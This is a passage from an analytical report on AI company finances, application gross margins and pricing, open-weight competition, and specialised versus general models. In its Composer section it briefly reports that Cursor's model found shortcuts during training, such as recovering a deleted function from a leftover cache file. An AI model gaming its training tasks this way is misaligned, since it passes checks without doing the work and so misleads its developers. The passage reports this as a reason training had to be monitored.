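Free cash flow looks better than the operating result. Tully calculates $3.45 billion for the first half, or 21% of revenue, close to the 25% that Peterson assumes only from year ten. But Anthropic rented nearly all its computing and spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital, and it now plans to buy chips for some data centres. It can also postpone some payments. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover chip rent while interest builds up at 9% a year. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion at once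 and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

By early November, Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. EconoTimes reports that about $70 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, $447.5 billion in total is due through 2030, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The $70 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would take in over a year if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Anthropic expects to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion on contracts without a fixed price.

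The payments due after the first twelve months and before 2031 average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to earn $1.72 for each dollar of those payments. Reuters reported a company forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, so that revenue is conceivable, but Anthropic would have little margin if revenue fell short.

Customers have made much smaller commitments. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. The company is offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

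Anthropic has some financial cushion. About $214 billion of its contracts are either cancellable or not yet in effect because certain conditions remain unmet. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion. It has grown this far without using up much of its investors' money, although many people describe it as burning cash.

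Cloud companies also take part of the revenue. Sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025, or $351 million. If the rate stayed the same, their fees came to about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

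These fees also make revenue comparisons unreliable. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the fee as an expense. This choice doesn't affect how much cash Anthropic keeps, but OpenAI has told investors that it inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that the method follows accounting rules because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service.

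### OpenAI's cash needs

OpenAI expects negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to a company presentation that the Financial Times reported on in September. Dey (2026), in *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In the presentation, OpenAI projects that its annual revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that it will spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure over the five years. IT之家's *AI太烧钱* (2026) puts projected revenue for the same period at $840 billion, which is less than the projected spending on computing and infrastructure.

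By July, OpenAI's expected cash deficit had shrunk from about $305 billion in May, while its forecast for computing had grown to $856 billion from the roughly $600 billion it gave investors in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The forecasts may use slightly different categories. Partners are financing much of the construction, so the cash deficit doesn't include all the money at risk.

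OpenAI expects the $122 billion it raised in March to run out in 2028. It would need roughly $156 billion more to cover the rest of the deficit, ignoring any cash it already had. If it sold that much new stock at a $1.2 trillion valuation, one of the prices investors have discussed, existing shareholders' stakes would shrink by roughly 12%.

In Peterson's main case, OpenAI generates a net $14.6 billion of cash over the first five years and has revenue of $178 billion in the fifth. OpenAI instead projects about twice that revenue and a $278 billion deficit. When Peterson spreads that deficit evenly over the five years, the revenue OpenAI needs in year ten rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. Even if OpenAI's revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030, it would then have to grow by about 36% a year for another five years.

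### Will open-weight models push prices down?

All these calculations assume that developers can charge well above the cost of running their models, and open-weight models could make that harder. Once a company publishes a model's weights, many cloud firms can host it without having to recover the cost of training it. Customers then pay close to the cost of computing for any task the open model does well enough. A closed developer can charge more only for tasks that need a better model, and it has to keep paying for training to have one. In Peterson's calculation, cutting the year-ten margin from 25% to 15% raises the two companies' combined revenue requirement from $2.79 trillion to $4.85 trillion.

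The argument grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful and cheaper open-weight model. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Axios that people should use excellent open models. He then signed a public letter in July supporting open weights, as did Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Axios suggests that the signatories see open models as a source of demand for what they sell. Nvidia sells chips whichever model runs on them. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that open models could be dangerous, and critics accused them of wanting regulation that would protect their businesses.

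Closed models have a short technical lead over downloadable ones. Using benchmark scores, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A company that mostly summarises documents may not care about either gap.

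Prices already show signs of pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without those reductions, Anthropic would have roughly broken even at the same usage instead of losing $567 million, although the lower prices probably encouraged some of that usage. OpenAI expects to cut some of its prices in response to open-weight models and Anthropic, according to IT之家's account of its presentation.

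Peterson also uses data from Vercel, a cloud platform that passes customers' requests to many models. Between June and July 2026, the number of OpenAI tokens on the platform nearly doubled, but their value at published prices rose by only about 15%. The data cover one platform over one month, and published prices leave out discounts. Customers may also have moved to cheaper OpenAI models, in which case open-weight rivals would explain only part of the gap.

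Investors heard a similar warning in early 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model. A writer at Axios suggested that it could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had put everything into the leading developers. He later conceded that he had been alarmist. OpenAI and Anthropic released much stronger models, and their revenue soared. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times the figure a year earlier, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

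Cheap models did not stop customers from buying expensive ones. Peterson adds that, besides the downloaded weights, a serious rival needs computing power, private data and the systems to serve customers. The companies that give away models today may also stop once they catch up. And Anthropic probably would not have paid extra for $5 billion of short-term computing in one quarter if customers had been leaving.

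The growth since 2025 is better evidence of demand than of margins. While computing is scarce, a developer can sell all its capacity at a good price. Keeping prices high will be harder when the capacity that developers have ordered is running and they need to fill it, with open models perhaps only a few months behind. Lower prices would help application companies, at least on costs.

### Income beyond selling access

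If selling access to their models can't justify the price, developers need other sources of income. OpenAI and Anthropic have started several, but all are tiny so far compared with the $330 billion to $367 billion in annual free cash flow that Peterson's main case requires from each company in year ten.

OpenAI's advertising pilot reached a pace of more than $100 million a year in under six weeks, but that is less than 0.01% of the required $1.32 trillion. Anthropic is not building an advertising network, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

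Both are also moving into services, helping businesses install AI and reorganise work around it. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it owned most of a new services firm, the OpenAI Deployment Company. Outside investors reportedly get a minimum return of 17.5%, with a cap on their profits, and OpenAI collects only what remains after that. Anthropic helped start a similar firm with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, reportedly investing about $300 million for a minority stake. The services market is large but not very profitable. Accenture produced $10.9 billion of cash on $69.7 billion of revenue in fiscal 2025, and a business of that size would supply only about 3% of the cash flow that either developer needs.

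Developers can also take stakes in the companies that use their models. OpenAI has one in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT services businesses. A minority stake brings in only dividends or a profit when it is sold, so Thrive's revenue doesn't count as OpenAI's.

Royalties could be worth far more. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed licensing deals and payments tied to results in scientific work. In a partnership with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The partners reported a 40% reduction in the cost of producing one protein, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share of the proceeds.

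A developer that earned a 5% royalty on a drug with sales of $10 billion a year would receive $500 million a year. It would need 66 such drugs to supply a tenth of the $330 billion. Owning the drugs outright would bring in much more per success, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology startup, Coefficient Bio. But an owner also pays for the trials and for the drugs that fail.

Partners may decide they don't need the developer. The robot maker Figure dropped OpenAI in 2025 and built its own models because its robots needed AI that its engineers could keep adapting to the hardware. Ginkgo, by contrast, could use a general model because its laboratory needed only a list of experiments to run. Peterson sees departures like Figure's as a limit on what developers can collect, since a customer that builds its own AI has little reason to share the proceeds with them.

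## What it costs to run an AI application

When a customer opens an ordinary accounting program one more time, the company that sells it pays almost nothing extra. An application company pays for every use of its AI. The money goes to a model developer, or to whoever supplies the computers that run an open-weight model, so a customer who uses the product more also costs more to serve. The company's gross margin is:

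gross margin = (revenue − tokens used × token price − other serving costs) ÷ revenue

Suppose a company charges $100 a month for a subscription. The subscriber uses 40 million tokens at an average of $1.50 per million, and hosting and support cost another $5.

| Case | Token cost | Other costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million tokens at $1.50 per million | $60 | $5 | 35% |
| Usage doubles at the same subscription price | $120 | $5 | −25% |
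| Half of the original 40 million tokens go to a model at $0.30 per million | $36 | $5 | 59% |

In the second case the company loses $25 a month on a customer who likes the product.

Investors care about gross margin because the money left after serving customers has to pay for engineers and sales staff and eventually provide a profit. A software company with revenue of $200 million and a gross margin of 80% has $160 million left. An AI company with a margin of 25% needs revenue of $640 million to have the same amount, so a fund that compares the two by revenue alone will overpay for the AI company.

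### Measured margins

Mature software companies can keep most of their revenue. Databricks, which mainly sells data software, has a gross margin above 80%, according to PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz argued early on, in *The New Business of AI and How It's Different from Traditional Software*, that AI companies would keep a smaller share because they pay for heavy computing and often for people to check the results.

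*State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025), published by the venture firm Bessemer in August 2025, describes two kinds of successful AI startup. "Supernovas" averaged $125 million of annual recurring revenue in their second year, with a gross margin of about 25% that was often negative, according to a footnote. "Shooting Stars" averaged $12 million in their second year, with a gross margin of about 60%. At those averages, a Supernova still made more than four times as much gross profit ($31 million against $7 million), so a low margin alone doesn't show that a company is a bad investment.

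ICONIQ, another investment firm, surveys executives at software companies that build AI products. The companies' average gross margin on those products was 41% in 2024, according to Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like*. It was 45% in 2025, and they projected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027, according to ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026).

Neither survey is a random sample. Bessemer's Supernova figures come from just ten companies, according to *The State of AI 2025* (nextbigteng, 2025), a newsletter version of the report by one of its authors. Bessemer chose those companies because they grew fast, so companies that lost money and closed are missing. ICONIQ's sample is larger, at about 305 executives in the second quarter of 2026, but they reported their own figures, and the most encouraging ones are forecasts. Both firms invest in AI companies, and ICONIQ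 discloses that some of the companies behind its data are its own investments.

The cost of serving free users may be missing too. Neither Bessemer's slides nor ICONIQ's summary explains how companies counted it. Suppose the company in the example has nine free users for each $100 subscriber, and each free user uses 2 million tokens a month. Those nine users cost the company $27 a month. Its gross margin is 8% if it counts the $27 as a cost of serving customers, but it can report 35% if it counts the $27 as marketing.

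Private application companies rarely publish margins that outsiders could use as a check. The few disclosures are vague. For example, PixVerse's maker has said that its products roughly cover their costs, excluding training.

Lenders and advisers seem to expect AI products to have lower gross margins than ordinary software for a while. BCG's *AI and the Future of Software* tells established software companies to expect gross margins of 50–60% on AI products in the short term. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaaS* (2026) recommends loan terms that take effect when a software company's gross margin falls below 60%, and the average AI product in ICONIQ's survey is already below that level.

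### Who pays when usage rises

Doubled usage hurts the company in the example because it charges by the seat, a fixed fee for each person who uses the product. The customer knows its bill in advance, and the application company bears the risk that people will use the product more than it expected. The company can also lose sales if the AI works very well, since a customer that needs fewer staff will buy fewer seats.

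Charging by use moves much of the cost risk to the customer. If the $100 subscription included 40 million tokens and the company charged $2.50 per million beyond that, the heavy user would pay $200 and cost $125 to serve, leaving a margin of 37.5%. But the customer's bill becomes unpredictable, which may lead the customer to ration its use or look for something cheaper. According to SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026), a summary of ICONIQ's survey, only 15% of companies that price by use absorb the whole inference cost.

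A company can also charge per completed result, so it earns money only when the AI succeeds. Suppose a customer service company charges $1 for each case its AI resolves and spends 30 cents on every attempt. If the AI resolves 60% of cases, each resolved case costs 50 cents and the margin is 50%. At a success rate of 40%, each resolved case costs 75 cents and the margin is 25%. Below 30%, the company loses money. The company bears all the cost risk, but it also keeps the savings if it finds a cheaper way to do the work.

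That risk is larger with agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One company in ICONIQ's survey budgeted 10 cents for each run of an automated workflow but paid more than $1.50, because the agents kept retrying and correcting themselves. A company that had charged 20 cents per run, expecting a 50% margin, would have lost more than $1.30 on each one.

Subscriptions were still the most common pricing method in mid-2026, used by 57% of the companies surveyed. Over six months, the share of companies that charged by use rose from 35% to 42%, and the share that charged by result rose from 18% to 23%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many companies combine methods, often with a subscription that covers a basic amount of use.

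### Sending work to cheaper models

An application company can also protect its margin by routing each task to the cheapest model that can do it adequately. The legal AI company Harvey does this, according to *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). A legal product might use a small model to sort documents and a more expensive one to draft an argument.

When the company can't tell in advance how hard a task is, it can try the cheap model first. Suppose that, per million tokens, it spends $0.30 on the cheap model and $0.15 on checking the answers, then repeats any task that fails the check on the $1.50 model. The total is $0.45 plus $1.50 times the failure rate, which is less than using the $1.50 model for every task as long as the cheap model fails less than 70% of the time.

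*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) argues that once a company can measure whether its product does the job, it can often replace large foundation models with simpler and cheaper ones. Both authors work at Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in testing. The tests have to catch the cheaper model's failures, because an undetected mistake in a contract could cost far more than the tokens saved. The paper also points out that errors compound over several steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a four-step task only 66% of the time, compared with 92% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. A cheap model that looks only slightly worse on single questions can therefore be much worse at a whole job.

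### How readily companies switch

The best public data on switching come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. (Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and one is also at Amazon. Both companies sell access to models.)

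On OpenRouter, the most popular model usually kept its position for only a few months. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed in February. But some of this turnover came from customers upgrading to a newer model from the same supplier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of the previous Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new one rose, while OpenAI's and Google's models lost very little. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among suppliers at some point in 2025.

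Azure's customers appear much less likely to switch models. In any month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and most of those that used several used one for more than 90% of their work. The records, which end in June 2025, mostly cover OpenAI's models, so a firm that also bought from Anthropic elsewhere would appear more loyal to one model than it was.

ICONIQ's survey respondents, who build AI products, used an average of 3.3 models in 2026. The share using Anthropic rose from 51% to 81% in six months. Adding a supplier is clearly easy, but a company can have accounts with three developers and still depend on one for nearly everything.

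In 2025, customers switched to cheaper models less than one might expect from price alone. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 45% in August to 25% in December. In a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) estimated that if one group of closed models becomes 10% more expensive, usage of another closed group rises by about 1.3% on average, but usage of an open group rises by less than 0.1%. Customers seem to treat open and closed models as different products, perhaps because benchmarks miss differences in reliability or because customers worry about privacy and support.

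Large price cuts had a much bigger effect in 2026. OpenAI discounted Terra and Luna, two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, from 27 July to 14 August. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily usage rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. Most of the gain in OpenAI's share came from other developers, and nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it.

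Open models have also recovered. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. A CNBC investigation cited by Forkast put Chinese models' share among American companies on the platform at 46%.

These shares are based on token counts, and Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) warns that this understates the share of spending that goes to suppliers whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. If open models process half the tokens at a tenth of the price, they account for only 9% of spending. Dataconomy adds that free promotions have inflated some models' totals. OpenRouter's users are mostly young companies and independent developers, who can switch suppliers more easily than a bank can.

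### Do falling token prices rescue margins?

Investors can hope that falling token prices will turn a company's poor margin into a good one. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a 600-fold fall between 2020 and 2026 and attributed the faster decline since May 2024 to competition.

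The original example shows what can happen after an 80% cut in the token price.

| What happens | Revenue | Costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $100 | $17 | 83% |
| Usage also rises tenfold | $100 | $125 | −25% |
| Rivals also force the subscription price down to $26 | $26 | $17 | 35% |

In the last row, the company has the same margin it started with, but its gross profit per customer has fallen from $35 to $9.

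A tenfold rise is extreme, but usage is growing quickly. Peterson cites OpenAI data showing that, for companies already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025, the models wrote about four times as many tokens by March 2026. The price per token would have to fall by about 75% to keep the cost of those tokens level. Dataconomy reports that agents now account for over half of the tokens models write on OpenRouter.

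Companies also spend their savings on better models. Throughout 2025, the average price that OpenRouter's users paid stayed close to $1 per million tokens for text sent to a model and between about $2 and $4 for text it generated, while the typical token came from a steadily more capable model. But in 2026, OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheap Chinese models spread. Since OpenRouter earns a percentage of what users spend, they were probably paying less per token too. Yet its total revenue grew by 29% a month over the four months to July, so spending on the platform was rising quickly, though some of that growth came from new customers.

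Short-term evidence is more encouraging. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one host of an open-weight model cuts its price by 10%, its usage rises by about 11%. Much of that increase is usage that moves from rival hosts, so total usage must rise less when all hosts cut their prices, and the total bill should fall at first. It can grow again later as companies redesign their products to use more AI.

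Prices also don't all fall together. In July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, according to Forkast, but kept its best model, Sol, at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, so an application company that needed Sol saved nothing. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that Google had scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December. The two models have the same price, but one uses fewer tokens per task, so a company can't tell what a task will cost from a price list alone.

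Competition between application companies is harder to measure, but Bessemer's low-margin Supernovas often gave up profit to win customers. When a supplier cuts its prices, an application company's rivals get the same cut and can use it to charge less.

ICONIQ's figures give a rough idea of how much companies have kept of the savings from cheaper tokens. If a company with a 41% margin in 2024 spent $45 of every $100 of revenue on tokens and $14 on other serving costs, a 90% fall in token prices would have raised its margin to about 81%, with nothing else changed. The actual average in 2025 was 45%, so most of the savings must have gone into more tokens, better models or lower prices for customers. The projected rise in 2026, to 53%, is larger, and SaaStr attributes it to routing and revenue growth as well as cheaper inference. Falling token prices therefore help most when a company limits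 usage or charges for it, and when its customers have no equally good product to switch to.

### The risk in Chinese open-weight models

Many of the cheap models that companies can route work to are Chinese. Forkast lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at about $0.44 per million tokens read and $0.87 per million written, after a 75% promotional discount. But Chinese models aren't always the cheapest. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $3 and $15, less than OpenAI's Sol but more than Terra, which costs $2 and $12.

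An American company that relies on Chinese open-weight models also takes a political risk. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published an investigation into the use of these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They call open-weight releases a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and warn that the models may behave in ways that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and the government later paid to remove.

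The investigation used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law.

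The comparison with Huawei seems to overestimate how long removal would take. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but it could stop using most of the others faster. Replacing a model also doesn't require work on phone masts, as removing Huawei equipment does. According to IANS, the committees also accept that hosting the models on American servers makes a company much less likely to send user data straight to China, though this doesn't address their concern about hidden behaviour.

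A forced switch could still be expensive. In the example, routing half of the tokens to a $0.30 model raised the margin from 35% to 59%. If the company had to replace that model with one at $0.60, the margin would fall to 53%. If the only adequate replacement cost $1.50, the margin would fall back to 35%.

A ban on Chinese models would create more work for companies that have trained one further for their own field. Harvey built its first legal model, Tenet, on Kimi K3, so it would have to repeat the training and testing on another model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would not cover most of Airbnb's use of them. But an application company's customers may include federal contractors, who could demand a different model before Congress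 passes anything.

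## Whether specialised models keep a lead over general ones

An application company can use a general model without modifying it or pay to train a specialised one. Training makes sense if the specialised model does the work better, or does it equally well for less money. But developers release stronger general models every few months, so the advantage also has to last long enough to recover the cost of training.

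### Finance and medicine in 2023

In March 2023, Wu and colleagues, nearly all at the financial data company Bloomberg, published *BloombergGPT*, which describes a language model they trained from scratch for finance. The model had 50 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and about half of its training text was financial. It beat three open-weight general models, the largest with 176 billion parameters, on most of the financial tests. On ConvFinQA, a test made up of linked questions that require arithmetic on company reports, BloombergGPT got 43% right and the best general model got 36%.

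OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al.) reported its results on several of the same tests. GPT-4 got 76% right on ConvFinQA. It scored 86 at judging whether sentences from financial news were positive, negative or neutral, compared with 51 for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names in financial documents, but a far simpler program trained only for that task beat both.

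Bloomberg had written only about 5 billion of the 363 billion tokens of financial text that Wu and colleagues collected. Most of the rest came from websites. GPT-4's win is therefore weak evidence of how much private data can help.

In medicine, the lead switched between specialised and general models several times. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% in May 2023 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. That November, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 scored 90.2% with careful prompting and no further training. For each question, their program found five similar questions and showed GPT-4 the answers, with reasoning that GPT-4 had written earlier. It then asked the new question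 five times with the options in different orders and took the most common answer. This method scored higher than a plain prompt, which got about 82%, but cost several times more per question.

Google retook the lead in spring 2024 with Med-Gemini, which scored 91.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model released that September, then scored 96% with an ordinary prompt, according to a later paper by Nori and colleagues. Scores that high make it hard to compare models, and the training data may include exam questions.

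Some medical models may never have outperformed the general models they were built from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) compared such pairs, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the prompt included three worked examples, the medical model was better in 12% of comparisons and worse in 38%, with no clear difference in the rest.

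In a more recent test, from December 2025, Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 medical tasks to OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools that doctors use, and to general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general models did better, and GPT-5 came first. Doctors may still prefer a tool that cites sources they trust, and benchmark scores may not reflect that.

### Why general models catch up, and where they may not

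A general-purpose developer sells the same model to millions of customers, so it can spend far more on training than a company that serves one profession. Much of what the model learns carries over between fields. For example, it can apply arithmetic and careful reading learned from other material to a balance sheet. Its training data also include a lot of public text about law, finance and medicine. Newer models work through a problem at length before answering, which probably explains much of o1-preview's score.

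General training helps less with data that look nothing like text. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar et al., 2025) describes Aurora, a model trained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. Its developers then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclones, and it beat established forecasting systems on many measures while using far less computing power. Evo 2, a biology model, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Tests of such models usually compare them with physical simulations or other scientific models, so the results don't measure a lead over a chatbot. A general model seems more likely to use Aurora as a tool than to replace it.

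Private data can protect a specialised model's lead only while developers of general models can't get it. Cursor's coding tool records how programmers work, which is data few developers could collect for themselves. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI and Cursor together trained Grok 4.5, a general model, on trillions of tokens of developer data. That data might otherwise have kept a specialised coding model ahead.

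Limits on cost and speed also favour specialised models. A company that runs the same kind of task millions of times can use a model that is mediocre at everything else.

### How to post-train an open-weight model

Application companies now rarely train a model from scratch the way Bloomberg did. They usually take an open-weight model and train it further, which is called post-training. Harvey post-trained Kimi K3 to make Tenet, a research preview it announced in August 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (Deutscher, 2026).

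Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the training, which Harvey carried out with Fireworks, a company that hosts and trains models:

1. Harvey prepared about 1,750 practice tasks. Each had a short instruction of the kind a law firm partner might give, a folder of client documents, and a checklist of facts, conclusions and citations that good work should contain. A typical checklist had about 50 items.
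2. The model attempted each task eight times in an isolated workspace, with tools for searching files, reading them and drafting documents.
3. A second model graded every attempt. The reward depended on the share of checklist items met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect result.
4. The training program compared the eight attempts and adjusted the model to make the choices in the better ones more likely. This method of learning from rewards is called reinforcement learning.

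Harvey trained a relatively small set of added parameters instead of changing all 2.8 trillion in the model. It also rewarded the model for using fewer tokens. The training material came from public legal sources, invented documents and paid experts, and none came from Harvey's customers. A rival with enough money could therefore assemble similar material.

Cursor added a training stage before reinforcement learning when it made its coding model, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained the model on a large body of code to improve its general knowledge of programming. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions with the same tools the model would have in Cursor's product. Cursor penalised long, expensive attempts more heavily on easy tasks than on hard ones.

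Cursor trained the next version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one example from *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model is asked to rebuild a feature deleted from a working program, and the program's existing tests show whether the new code works. The model sometimes found shortcuts, so Cursor had to monitor the training for them. In one case, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

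### How much better is Tenet?

Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). A model passes a task only if its work meets every item on the checklist. Fireworks published LAB scores for Tenet and its base model.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |

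Harvey ranks Tenet second on LAB and first on LAB Contracts among the models it compared. The contracts result is weak evidence of an improvement because the test has only 50 tasks, so each task is worth two percentage points.

Tenet's 15-point gain on APEX Agents also overstates the effect of its training. A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools. Harvey ran Tenet in Harvey's own harness, where the untrained Kimi K3 scores 67.5%, so the harness accounts for almost 9 points of the gain and the training for about 6.5. Tenet gained 6 points on Redline Bench, which is a fairer test because it comes from another company, Crosby, and Harvey used Crosby's harness.

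Tenet costs slightly more per LAB task than Kimi K3, at $5.92 against $5.62, but it passes more often, so each passed task costs about $30 rather than about $52. A law firm would still have to find and correct the 80% of tasks that Tenet fails, and a lawyer's time costs far more than the tokens.

Kimi, Moonshot's website, reports another set of LAB results, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The untrained Kimi K3 scored 26.7% there, compared with 14.2% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and zero for Kimi K2.6. The firm used a different harness and grader, so nobody should conclude that Kimi K3 beats Tenet. But the results suggest that a new general model can improve legal work more than Harvey's training did. (The jump from zero may exaggerate the progress, since a model that misses one item on every checklist also scores zero.)

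Harvey reports larger advantages on narrower jobs. One of its models fills in tables from up to 10,000 documents, such as the terms of every contract in a collection. It beat the strongest competing models by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost. Another, with only 27 billion parameters, learned the contents of a simulated law firm's files in advance. It about matched leading general models at finding relevant past work, and each query cost 90% less. Harvey ran these tests itself too, but they are closer to the argument that private data gives specialised models an advantage, because a firm's files are not in a general model's training data.

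Harvey has lost a lead over general models before. OpenAI built Harvey a custom legal model and reported in April 2024 that lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. By the spring of 2025, general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had beaten the custom model on Harvey's own test, and Harvey dropped the model, according to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*. With Tenet, Harvey is training models again, this time with weights it can download and keep.

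### Composer and the case for lower cost

Cursor also tests its models mainly on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Its tasks come from the company's engineers, who often describe a problem in a sentence or two. On the March 2026 version, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, 58.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The gain over Kimi K2.5 was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran it and 73.0% according to Moonshot. Cursor argues that public tests are unrealistic because they describe each problem in detail and usually need changes to only 7–10 lines of code, while the median CursorBench task needs 181. That objection is reasonable, but Cursor trained Composer 2 on tasks that resemble CursorBench, so the 25-point gain there probably overstates how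 much better the model would be elsewhere.

In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi K2.5. By early July, Cursor had published the following results on a harder version of CursorBench. Costs are based on each model's published token prices.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, maximum | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 64.8% | $11.02 |
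| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62.6% | $3.59 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Composer 2.5 was never the best model in this test, but GPT-5.5 cost more than six times as much for a similar score. Composer 2.5 also stayed ten points ahead of Kimi K2.7 Code, a newer Moonshot model made for programming, so a better base model had not yet eliminated the benefit of Cursor's training.

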